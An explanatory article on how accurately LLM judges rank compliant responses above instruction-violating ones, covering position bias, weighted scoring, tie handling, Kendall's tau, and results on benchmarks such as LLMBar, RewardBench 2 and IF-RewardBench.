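# How reliably LLM judges rank responses that follow instructions above responses that break them

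## What is an LLM judge asked to do when it ranks two responses?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to evaluate the responses of language models. It reads an instruction with one or two responses and returns a preference or a score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheaper substitute for human raters on open-ended questions, which have no reference answer for a program to match. They found that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

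In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) treat a judge as a combination of a base model and a prompting strategy. The same model with a different prompt is therefore a different judge, and its accuracy can differ.

LLM judges are mainly used to compare models and to supply a training signal. To compare models, developers put the same questions to each one, have the judge pick the better answers, and rank the models by how often they win. MT-bench, the test set of Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions for this purpose. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a judge for training. They had it label which of two candidate responses was better, trained a reward model to reproduce those labels, and then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to earn high rewards. They also tried skipping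 the reward model and using the judge's own score as the reward. Human raters liked summaries from the judge-trained model as much as summaries from a model trained on human labels, and Lee and colleagues estimated that the judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much.

When an LLM judge is used to compare models, its mistakes move a model up or down the ranking, but in training they reward the wrong behaviour, which the model then learns.

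An LLM judge should prefer a response that does what the user asked to one that doesn't, whatever other qualities it has to weigh. This preference is convenient to test because there is usually a right answer. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other departs from it. Expert annotators agreed on the better output 94% of the time. On MT-bench, where raters simply chose the answer they preferred, experts agreed 81% of the time, even after Zheng and colleagues excluded ties.

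### Constraints and compliance

An instruction is the whole request that a user gives a model, and a constraint is one checkable requirement within it. A compliant response satisfies every constraint, and a violating response breaks at least one. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, includes an instruction with two constraints. The user asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. A response with four bullet points and 80 words is compliant. A response with four bullet points and 130 words breaks the word limit, so it is a violating response however good its tips are. *AM-Thinking-v1* describes a training reward based on the same rule, with a value of 1 if the response met every constraint and 0 otherwise.

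Neither constraint in the example needs a judge, because a few lines of code can count bullet points and words. This approach goes back to IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify. Some constraints set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, while others require or forbid particular keywords, require JSON output, or ban commas. Zhou and colleagues wrote the 541 prompts by adding one to three constraints to a basic request, removing combinations that made no sense, rephrasing the rest with a language model and editing each by hand. GPT-4 satisfied 84% of the individual constraints, but only 77% of the prompts under the all-or-nothing rule, which requires a response to meet every constraint in its prompt.

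Code can also make mistakes when it checks whether a response follows an instruction. If the instruction says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact text match, and the checker reports a violation that most readers would not see. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose check, which tries every combination of removing common formatting, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version passes. The loose check can make the opposite error and pass a response that breaks the instruction, because removing the first line can bring an overlong response under a word limit. Zhou and colleagues kept the strict check as their main measure. When researchers use code to test a judge, a few of the judge's apparent errors may be the checker's mistakes.

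A larger limitation is that code can check only some instructions. No program can settle whether a response obeys "write with a funny tone", an example Zhou and colleagues give. Later benchmarks have widened the range of constraints that code can check, and IFBench (2025) has 58 types. But *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still relies on an LLM judge for FollowBench, which includes constraints of style and situation that code cannot check. People need judges mostly for constraints like these, on which judges are also harder to test. A judge's accuracy on constraints that code can check is indirect evidence of its reliability on the others.

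### Pairwise comparison and position bias

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the instruction and two responses, labelled A and B, and must answer A, B or tie. The simplest way to get a verdict is to read the answer it prints. A finer method uses the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher takes the probabilities of the three permitted answers and rescales them to sum to one. The researcher then swaps the two responses, runs the prompt again, matches the labels back to the original responses and averages the two sets of probabilities. Lee and colleagues used this procedure without the tie option.

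In a made-up example, the judge sees the compliant response first and gives it a probability of 0.55, the violating response 0.35 and a tie 0.10. With the order reversed, the compliant response gets 0.40, the violating response 0.50 and a tie 0.10. The averages are 0.475, 0.425 and 0.10, so the compliant response wins narrowly. If the researcher had asked only once, the winner would have depended on the order.

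The judge in this example has a position bias, meaning it tends to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured this by generating two similar answers to each MT-bench question with one model and having judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, and in 75% of cases it favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, since people could not always tell the answers apart, and position has the most influence when little else separates two responses. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports a large positional bias even when the prompt stressed that the judge should disregard the order.

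Showing a judge two responses in only one order cannot reveal how much of its preference comes from position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models the judge using θ, the strength of its preference for the compliant response, and β, the strength of its preference for the first position. The log-odds of the compliant response beating the violating one are 2θ + 2β when the compliant response comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. One order gives one equation with two unknowns. With both orders, adding the two log-odds and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. In the made-up case the log-odds are about 0.45 and −0.22, so θ is roughly 0.06 and β roughly 0.17. The preference for the first position is therefore about three times as strong as the preference for the compliant response. The calculation assumes that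 position bias is equally strong in both orders and for all pairs, which may not be true of real judges.

Newer judges may still need the precaution against position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls the bias negligible in five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with a lean of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But it measured the bias on pairs of identical responses, where a judge only has to detect that the texts match. Zheng and colleagues report that the 2023 judges always declared a tie between identical answers but were strongly biased when the answers were merely similar.

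Evidence from responses that differ is less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare summaries of the same text in both orders. The order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons. In 794 of these the judge chose whichever response came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. The order affected 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's comparisons, and that judge favoured one position only mildly. The direction of the bias has also changed since 2023, when most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested favoured the first answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), a broader study of language models, finds that the bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering. Running each comparison in both orders is a worthwhile precaution unless someone has tested the particular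 judge on responses that differ.

### Absolute scoring

In absolute scoring, the judge sees the instruction and one response, and scores that response on a fixed scale, say 1 to 7. It scores the other response in a separate prompt, and the response with the higher score ranks higher.

The researcher can also use the probabilities here instead of the printed number. The score is then the sum of s × p(s) over the seven possible scores, where p(s) is the probability that the judge assigns to score s. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores 5, 6 and 7, the response gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.1. Lee and colleagues computed their direct reward this way, on a scale of 1 to 10.

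The weighted score keeps information that the printed score loses. Suppose the violating response gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on scores of 5, 6 and 7. Its weighted score is 5.7, so the judge ranks it below the compliant response. But the most likely score is 6 for both, so a researcher who read only the printed scores would record a tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that, with a nine-point scale and no written reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On those tied pairs, the weighted scores favoured the right response about 70% of the time. Across all their tests of single scores and pairwise judgments, the weighted mean was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases.

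Absolute scoring also needs fewer prompts when there are many models to compare. Ranking 20 models by pairwise comparison takes 190 pairings per question, or 380 prompts if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas absolute scoring takes 20. However, Zheng and colleagues note that separate scores may miss small differences between two responses and may shift more than pairwise verdicts do with a different judge.

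Because the judge sees each response in a separate prompt, neither can gain from coming first. The order in which the prompt lists the possible scores may still matter, and swapping the two responses does not control for this. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) investigates this position bias within the scoring rubric by rotating the order of the scores.

### Ranking accuracy and ties

Both formats rank the two responses, so both can be measured by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge places the compliant response above the violating one. A judge that must choose and picks at random gets 50% on average. So does a judge that always picks the first response, if each response comes first equally often. But the second judge is less consistent, because it never picks the same response when the order is swapped, while the random judge does so half the time.

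Ties complicate the measure. One response in each pair is compliant and the other is not, so a tie is never the right answer, but it is not as bad as preferring the violation. Take a judge with 60 correct verdicts, 10 wrong ones and 30 ties. Its accuracy depends on a bookkeeping decision:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Accuracy | Random choice among A, B and tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 60 / 100 | 60% | 33% |
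| Count as half correct | (60 + 15) / 100 | 75% | 50% |
| Drop from the total | 60 / 70 | 86% | 50% |

All three ways of scoring ties are defensible. Counting them as errors suits a user who needs a decision on every pair. Wang and colleagues count each tie as half correct. Dropping ties shows how far to trust the judge when it picks a winner, but it inflates the score of a judge that declares a tie whenever the choice is hard, so the score means little without the tie rate.

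Counting ties or leaving them out changes published numbers as much as it changes the invented ones. GPT-4's agreement with human experts on MT-bench was 66% with ties included and 85% without them, against chance levels of 33% and 50%. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement of 63% among MT-bench's human raters as low against a chance level of 50%, but the 63% includes ties, so the right chance level is 33%.

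How ties are counted also affects any comparison between weighted scoring and pairwise judging. Counting them as errors penalises pairwise judging more, because pairwise judges may declare ties freely, while weighted scores almost never tie exactly.

Swapping the order of the responses can itself create ties. Zheng and colleagues recommend a cautious rule under which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. Soumik applied this rule to 200 pairs from LLMBar and scored the ties as errors. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o, though neither judge had become worse at spotting violations. When the two orders disagree, one verdict is correct, so a single prompt would be right about half the time on those pairs, but this scoring counts them all as wrong. GPT-4o's 11-point drop therefore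 implies that its verdict changed with the order on roughly 22% of the pairs, if it rarely declared ties itself. Counting ties as half correct would have left its accuracy about the same.

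## How often do LLM judges prefer the compliant response?

A judge's accuracy depends as much on the pairs of responses it compares as on the judge itself. On the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose the right output about 73% of the time in 2023, and Google's newer Gemini-3-Flash reaches 89%. On IF-RewardBench, a harder benchmark from 2026, the best judge orders about 80% of pairs correctly, while people order about 88% correctly. Some judges that do well on LLMBar score close to chance on IF-RewardBench.

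### Polished answers to the wrong question

Zeng and colleagues split LLMBar into a natural set of 100 pairs and an adversarial set of 319. They drew the natural set from existing collections of human preferences, and discarded or rewrote every pair in which neither output was objectively better. In one discarded pair, the instruction asked for a yes-or-no question and the outputs were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" Both outputs comply, so the original preference label reflected taste.

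In the adversarial set, the violating output tends to look better than the compliant one. Zeng and colleagues produced these pairs in four ways:

- For the Neighbor subset, they searched a dataset for a second instruction that resembled the first but asked for something different. A weak model answered the first instruction. The violating output was an answer to the second, by a stronger model or a person. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The compliant output is just "96" (the weak model had answered 144, and the researchers corrected it). The violating output explains the general formula clearly and never gives the number.
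- For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the second instruction and ChatGPT answered it. A question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" thus gets an explanation of "bigger fish to fry".
- For GPTOut, they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked right but didn't help. One request for a nickname got the reply that the new nickname was "Nickname".
- They wrote the Manual pairs themselves. One instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The compliant output says there was an independence referendum, while the violating one spends a paragraph on the region's culture and politics without mentioning the vote.

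The researchers then filtered the candidates for difficulty. Four ChatGPT-based judges compared each pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts, and any pair that most of the verdicts got right was dropped from the set. The researchers checked the remaining pairs by hand. With a plain prompt that asked only for the better output, the judges had these accuracies:

| Set | Pairs | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
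|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5% | 82.0% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | 64.2% | 51.1% | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| GPTInst | 92 | 76.6% | 66.8% | 29.3% | 25.5% |
| GPTOut | 47 | 76.6% | 62.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Manual | 46 | 75.0% | 62.0% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Adversarial mean | 319 | 73.1% | 60.7% | 32.0% | 32.6% |

The adversarial mean gives the four subsets equal weight. Weighting them by size would lower GPT-4's score to about 71%, because Neighbor is the largest and hardest subset. Two experts agreed on 95% of a sample of 60 adversarial pairs. Better prompts raised GPT-4's score to 82.8%, still clearly below the experts' rate of agreement.

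ChatGPT's score is far below the 50% that guessing would give, but the filter had removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT could judge correctly. Llama 2's result is more informative because it did just as badly without playing any part in the filtering, although the filter may have favoured pairs that are hard for any model with ChatGPT's biases. Both judges chose the better output more than three-quarters of the time on the natural set, but on the filtered pairs they usually chose a polished answer that addressed a different question.

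Most LLMBar pairs test whether the judge noticed what the user asked for. Zeng and colleagues also ran a smaller test with constraints on wording, which are more like a requirement to write exactly three paragraphs. They took a weak model's response and a better reference response to the same request, and searched for a constraint that only the weak response satisfied. They added this constraint to the instruction and stated that it took priority over quality. Random guessing would pick the compliant response 50% of the time. GPT-4, the strongest judge of 2023, picked it 46.6% of the time with a prompt that told it to prioritize following the instruction, and 55.6% with its best prompt. PaLM 2 picked it 19.1% of the time with the first prompt.

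### One compliant response among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers six skills, one of which is following precise instructions. For this skill, it uses 160 real requests from chatbot users, each with an added constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". Code sorted the responses into compliant and violating ones, and each test item combines one compliant response with three violating ones. In one item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. One violating response has an emoji only at the end of its last sentence.

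All four responses to a prompt come from the same model. This makes them more alike in quality, so a response that meets the constraint should be better than one that misses it. Malik and colleagues explain that it is unclear whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They also checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the response worse, and left out some of the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

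A judge that picks one of the four responses at random is right 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 61.9% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54.4% and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each judge, one asking it to pick the best response and the other asking it to rate each response separately, and reported the better result. With only 160 test prompts, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way, which is small enough to clearly distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from Claude Opus 4, but not from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

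A rough conversion makes these scores comparable with accuracy on pairs. It assumes that each response has a fixed strength, that the judge picks a response with probability proportional to its strength, and that the three violating responses are equally strong. If the compliant response is w times as strong as each of the others, the judge picks it from four with probability w / (w + 3) and from a pair with probability w / (w + 1). A score of 61.9% then gives a w of about 4.9, which corresponds to 83% on pairs. Claude Opus 4's 41.9% corresponds to 68%. A judge with a low score on sets of four can therefore still rank most pairs correctly.

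### Ranking responses that are all imperfect

LLMBar and RewardBench 2 both have one right answer per item, but a judge used in training often has to rank several responses that each break at least one constraint. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of ranking with 842 instructions, which have an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests and 202 come at the end of a conversation whose earlier constraints may still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages.

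For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses. The researchers dropped responses that didn't belong to any usable pair, which left 6,011. They used a program to check the constraints where possible. For the rest, two people judged every response against every constraint, and an inspector settled disagreements and rechecked about a third of the other cases. The two people initially agreed on 92% of their labels.

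These labels determine the correct order. One response outranks another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one, a relation known as Pareto dominance. An example from the benchmark has four constraints. The response must be a meaningful sentence, have at least eight words, use at most ten different letters, and come with a list of those letters. The four responses compare as follows:

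| Response | Constraints broken |
|---|---|
| "I see three green trees in the street", with a letter list | None |
| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat", with a letter list | Letter limit |
| "She sees bees at the tree" | Word minimum, letter list |
| "The brown fox is runing" | Word minimum, letter limit, letter list |

The first response ranks above the other three, and the fox sentence ranks last. The rule doesn't rank the cat and bees sentences against each other. The cat sentence breaks fewer constraints, but it breaks one that the bees sentence satisfies, so ranking them would require deciding which constraint matters more. The rule avoids such decisions, but this means excluding every pair that requires one.

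Wen and colleagues then kept the 9,145 ranked pairs (71%) on which two reviewers agreed. They removed pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly. They also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style or the lower-ranked one was better written. LLMBar's adversarial set contains many violating outputs that are more polished than the compliant ones. IF-RewardBench excludes such pairs, so a preference for attractive writing is unlikely to explain low scores on it.

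The higher-ranked response in a pair may also break some constraints, so the benchmark tests more than ranking accuracy as defined earlier. The judge still has to identify which constraints each response breaks.

### Kendall's tau

Wen and colleagues report Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. If a judge puts C pairs in the right order and D pairs in the wrong order, with no ties, then

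tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is the share of pairs a judge ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so a judge with accuracy p has a tau of 2p − 1. A perfect judge has a tau of 1, a random judge averages 0, and a judge that is always wrong has −1. A tau of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of 80%.

Ties complicate the conversion. Wen and colleagues use a version of tau called tau-b, which equals (C − D) / √((C + D)(C + D + T)) when the judge ties T pairs that the correct ranking separates. The judge from the earlier example, with 60 correct verdicts, 10 wrong ones and 30 ties, has a tau-b of 50 / √(70 × 100), or about 0.60. Converting that as if there were no ties gives 80%, which is between the 75% from counting ties as half correct and the 86% from dropping them.

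In the main test, the judge received a checklist of the constraints and marked each one as met or unmet, and the response's score was the share it met. Such scores tie often, so the accuracies in this table are approximate:

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Approximate accuracy | F1 on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 88% | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | 80% | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 76% | 0.610 |
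| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 71% | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 70% | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 62% | 0.335 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.181 | 59% | 0.251 |

Gemini-3-Pro, the best judge, gets about one pair in five wrong, and people get about one in eight wrong. These people did not help create the labels, and their errors suggest that some labels are debatable or some violations are hard to spot, even after a review that removed over a quarter of the pairs. The human score is a fairer target for a judge than a perfect score, and Gemini-3-Pro's score is closer to it than to those of the open models at the bottom of the table.

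### Missed violations

The last column of the table gives each judge's F1 score, which measures how well it detects broken constraints. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge reports), or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a set of responses contains 25 violations and a judge reports 15 of them, along with five false alarms. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is about 0.67, close to Gemini-3-Pro's 0.681.

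Every judge was much better at recognising met constraints than violations. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 on met constraints was 0.909, and even Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.840. But responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85 on met constraints and zero on violations. Qwen-2.5-72B did no better than this on met constraints, and its score of 0.251 on violations means it missed most of them or raised many false alarms.

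Part of the gap between the two F1 scores arises because violations are rare. A judge that correctly labelled 90% of met constraints and 90% of broken ones would score about 0.93 on met constraints and 0.82 on broken ones. The rarity of violations can't explain scores as low as those of the open models.

By contrast, *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following over long conversations, found that all four of its judges, including GLM-4.7 and GPT-oss-120B, were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. To test the judges, the researchers paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had models write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. The difference likely has two causes. A model told to violate a constraint will probably do so blatantly, while the violations in IF-RewardBench are failures by models that were trying to comply. The SEQUOR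 judges also saw equal numbers of compliant and violating answers, so violations were not rare.

LLM judges seem to miss ordinary failures easily. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), people and an LLM judge checked 486 constraints on proposals that models had developed over several turns. People marked 12.6% of the constraints as unsatisfied, and the judge marked 5.3%. In 21 cases, people reported a clear violation where the judge reported none.

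Judges' accuracy also depends on the type of constraint. Wen and colleagues found that judges did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a 15-line poem or JSON output. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and situation constraints, which code can't check. Situation constraints involve role-playing a character or answering within a described scene.

Judges were also better at checking several independent requirements than a sequence of tasks or a conditional instruction. One conditional instruction asks for a description of a painting, written in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The judge must first work out whether there is an animal, and if it gets that wrong, it will check for the wrong language.

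Accuracy also fell when instructions contained more constraints and when stronger models wrote the responses. Wen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write better and more uniform responses, which are harder to tell apart. If so, a judge has to improve to stay as accurate when the models it evaluates get better.

Judging may also be harder when the material is long. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 logs of coding agents, which are models that carry out software tasks step by step. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrower questions, such as whether the agent had used excessive resources. They had trouble deciding whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action in the log.

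### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Some other IF-RewardBench errors occur when the system prompt and the user's message conflict. About a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt come from IHEval, an earlier benchmark in which the two often conflict. The correct ranking gives priority to the system prompt, since developers use it to set rules that users should not be able to override.

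Most judges sided with the user when they compared responses in pairs without a checklist, and 14 of 16 had a negative tau. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, meaning it picked the right response in only about 22% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, or about 26%. Only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) did better than chance, but not by much.

In one case, the system prompt required a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asked for at least two sentences in single quotation marks about why Algiers is the best place for a vacation. Gemini-3-Flash preferred the response that obeyed the system prompt, on the grounds that system prompts have the highest priority. GLM-4.6 identified this response as following the system prompt, but chose the other because it followed the user's latest and more specific request. GPT-5-mini also chose the response that followed the user's request.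 Gemini-3-Flash was inconsistent, and in another case it preferred the response that followed the user's formatting rules.

GLM-4.6 identified which instructions each response had followed but gave priority to the wrong prompt. This error should be easier to correct than a missed violation, perhaps by telling the judge which prompt takes precedence.

These conflicts account for much of the apparent difficulty of system prompts. Without a checklist, GLM-4.6 had a tau of 0.359 on single requests and 0.189 on instructions with a system prompt. If 0.189 is a plain average over 247 instructions, removing the 50 from IHEval raises it to about 0.38. The same calculation gives about 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 0.397 on single requests, and about 0.57 for Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 0.589. For these three judges, a system prompt that doesn't conflict with the user seems to add little difficulty.

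### The same judges on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues also ran their judges on LLMBar's adversarial set and RewardBench 2's instruction-following subset, so scores on the three benchmarks can be compared directly. The IF-RewardBench scores below come from pairwise comparison without a checklist. Wen and colleagues did not test people or Gemini-3-Pro in that setting.

| Judge | LLMBar adversarial (chance 50%) | RewardBench 2 (chance 25%) | IF-RewardBench tau (chance 0) | Tau as accuracy (chance 50%) |
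|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 0.513 | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 71.3% | 0.456 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 0.288 | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 51.3% | 0.270 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 38.1% | 0.054 | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 70.5% | 41.9% | 0.048 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 33.1% | 0.000 | 50% |

LLMBar is close to saturation. The top four judges score within four points of each other and not far below the experts' 95% agreement rate, so the benchmark can no longer separate them. It has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on its pairs. On IF-RewardBench, the same four judges' scores span a much wider range, and all are well short of perfect.

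Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, two open models from 2024, score almost zero on IF-RewardBench. But Llama-3.3-70B gets 83% on LLMBar, more than GPT-4 got in 2023 with its best prompt. Llama can usually tell an answer to the question from an answer to a different one, but it does little better than guessing when it compares two similar responses to an instruction with five constraints. A good LLMBar score is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank responses to complex instructions.

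Dedicated reward models show the same gap. Malik and colleagues measured Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 66.3% on RewardBench 2's instruction-following subset, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On IF-RewardBench, its tau is 0.133, or about 57% accuracy, and no other reward model scored higher.

All the judges in the table and the three in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026) date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have come out since then, and they may well rank responses more accurately. Newer judges did steadily better than older ones on all three benchmarks, which gives some reason to expect this.

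### Choosing the best of eight

To measure how much a judge's mistakes change the outcome, Wen and colleagues took 300 new instructions from a chat platform, generated eight responses to each with a single model, and had the judge pick the best. They then used human labels to calculate the share of constraints that the chosen response satisfied.

When GPT-5-mini compared responses in pairs, the responses it chose satisfied 85.7% of their constraints. The figure was 85.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, 80.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, and 79.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The best and worst of these judges differ by about six points on this measure, although their accuracies on IF-RewardBench range from chance to 76%.

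The differences are small because the eight responses come from one model and most of them are fairly good. Llama-3.1-8B ranks responses no better than chance on IF-RewardBench, so its 79.6% is probably close to what random picking would give. Even a perfect judge could improve on random picking only by the difference between the best of the eight responses and the average one.

The responses that Llama-3.1-8B chose broke 20.4% of their constraints, and those that GPT-5-mini chose broke 14.3%. This six-point difference is a 30% reduction in the rate of broken constraints, a worthwhile improvement for a user who needs every constraint met.

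Malik and colleagues found a similar levelling-off when they used reward models for training. Nine reward models with overall RewardBench 2 scores between about 50 and 69 produced language models of nearly equal quality. These language models averaged 59.5 to 60.7 on a set of nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. A reward model that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 brought the average down to 38.0. These scores cover many skills besides instruction following. Reward models built on a different base model or trained on different prompts did worse than expected from their benchmark scores.

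## How do researchers make one violation more severe than another?

Researchers usually make a violation more severe by having the response break more constraints. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues used three constraints per prompt, so the mildest violating response should break one and the worst should break all three. But in the example they print, the three responses seem to break one, one and two. Counting broken constraints also doesn't measure how far a response misses a constraint or how much the user cares about it.

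### IFEval-TweakSet

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, introduced a test set called IFEval-TweakSet. They simplified 400 prompts from IFEval, choosing kinds of constraint that are easy for a model to follow because every prompt had to have a compliant response.

Each prompt has a question and a separate format section, which lists three compatible constraints in random order. For example, one prompt pairs a request for a summary of how to pay taxes with a format section that requires exactly three paragraphs, three keywords, and bullet points in one of the paragraphs. The researchers told the judge to assess only the format, so a better explanation of taxes should earn no credit.

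GPT-4 wrote one compliant response to each prompt and three violating ones. Severity-1 responses are meant to break one constraint, Severity-2 responses two and Severity-3 responses all three. The researchers checked compliance by searching the text for the required features (string matching). They also had GPT-4 write an assertive version at each severity level, which brings the total to seven responses per prompt. Judges compare the compliant response with each of the other six, making 2,400 pairs across 400 prompts.

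Because every prompt appears at every level, a difference in accuracy between levels can't come from one level having harder prompts.

### The camera advertisement

In the example from Tripathi and colleagues, a user asks for a template for a portable camera advertisement. The response must use capitalised words, but no more than four, to stress the main points. The whole response must be in double quotes and include the keyword "innovative".

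The compliant response puts INNOVATIVE, LIGHTWEIGHT, EASY-TO-USE and HIGH-QUALITY in capitals. That is four words if a hyphenated term counts as one, but seven if it doesn't. The response also contains "Capture Every Moment", which adds three more if initial capitals count. It complies on the most natural reading, though a strict program might reject it.

This table checks all seven responses against the three constraints. The last column shows the count if the quotation marks were added to the responses in typesetting.

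| Response | Capitals for stress | Double quotes | "innovative" | Broken, as printed | Broken, if quotes were added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Four | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Severity-1 | None | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Severity-2 | None | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Severity-3 | None | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| Severity-1, assertive | None | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Severity-2, assertive | None | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
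| Severity-3, assertive | None | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |

As printed, the Severity-2 response breaks the same single constraint as the Severity-1 response, and the Severity-3 response breaks two constraints instead of three. If the quotation marks are only formatting, those two labels are correct, but then the compliant response breaks one constraint and the Severity-1 response breaks two. The first four labels are all correct only if the marks are part of the compliant and Severity-1 responses but were added to the Severity-2 and Severity-3 responses. The marks are probably part of all four responses, because the same paper prints a set of responses about Arctic weather without any.

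The capitals constraint is ambiguous. Most people would say that a response with no stressed words ignores the request, but a program that only enforces the maximum of four would pass it. If only the maximum matters, the Severity-1 and Severity-2 responses fully comply, and a judge would be right to declare them tied with the first response.

The assertive version of the Severity-2 response calls the camera "revolutionary" and never uses the word "innovative", so it breaks two constraints, whereas the plain version breaks one. It also reads more like a rewrite of the Severity-1 response, since both mention visual technology, adventurers, crystal-clear images and a pocket-sized design.

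The Arctic example has a similar fault. The user forbids the words "yes" and "no", and the original response uses neither. The assertive version contains "no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH", although Tripathi and colleagues describe it as equally compliant. In both examples, the change in tone also made the response follow the instructions less well, which should have made it easier for a judge to reject.

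### Errors in the rest of the set

Either the string checks let some wrong labels through, or the printed text differs from the text that the judges saw. The two examples can't show how often this happened, because authors choose examples to illustrate a design, not at random. Even a faulty prompt drawn at random would be weak evidence that faults were common, since a set with 5% faulty prompts would still produce one in 1 out of 20 draws.

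Similar errors occur in other benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists eight suspect items among the 160 in the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2. The prompt for one item requires at least ten palindromes, and none of the four responses, including the one labelled compliant, fully meets the requirement.

If many Severity-2 responses in IFEval-TweakSet break only one constraint, the first two severity levels are almost the same test, and accuracy will differ less between them than it should. Ranking accuracy at each level is still meaningful as long as the compliant response follows every constraint and the violating response breaks at least one.

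### Using a model's ordinary failures

The violations in IFEval-TweakSet, like those in *SEQUOR*, are deliberate, so they may be unusually blatant. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary failures instead. Its benchmark, IFBench, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name with 58 types of constraint.

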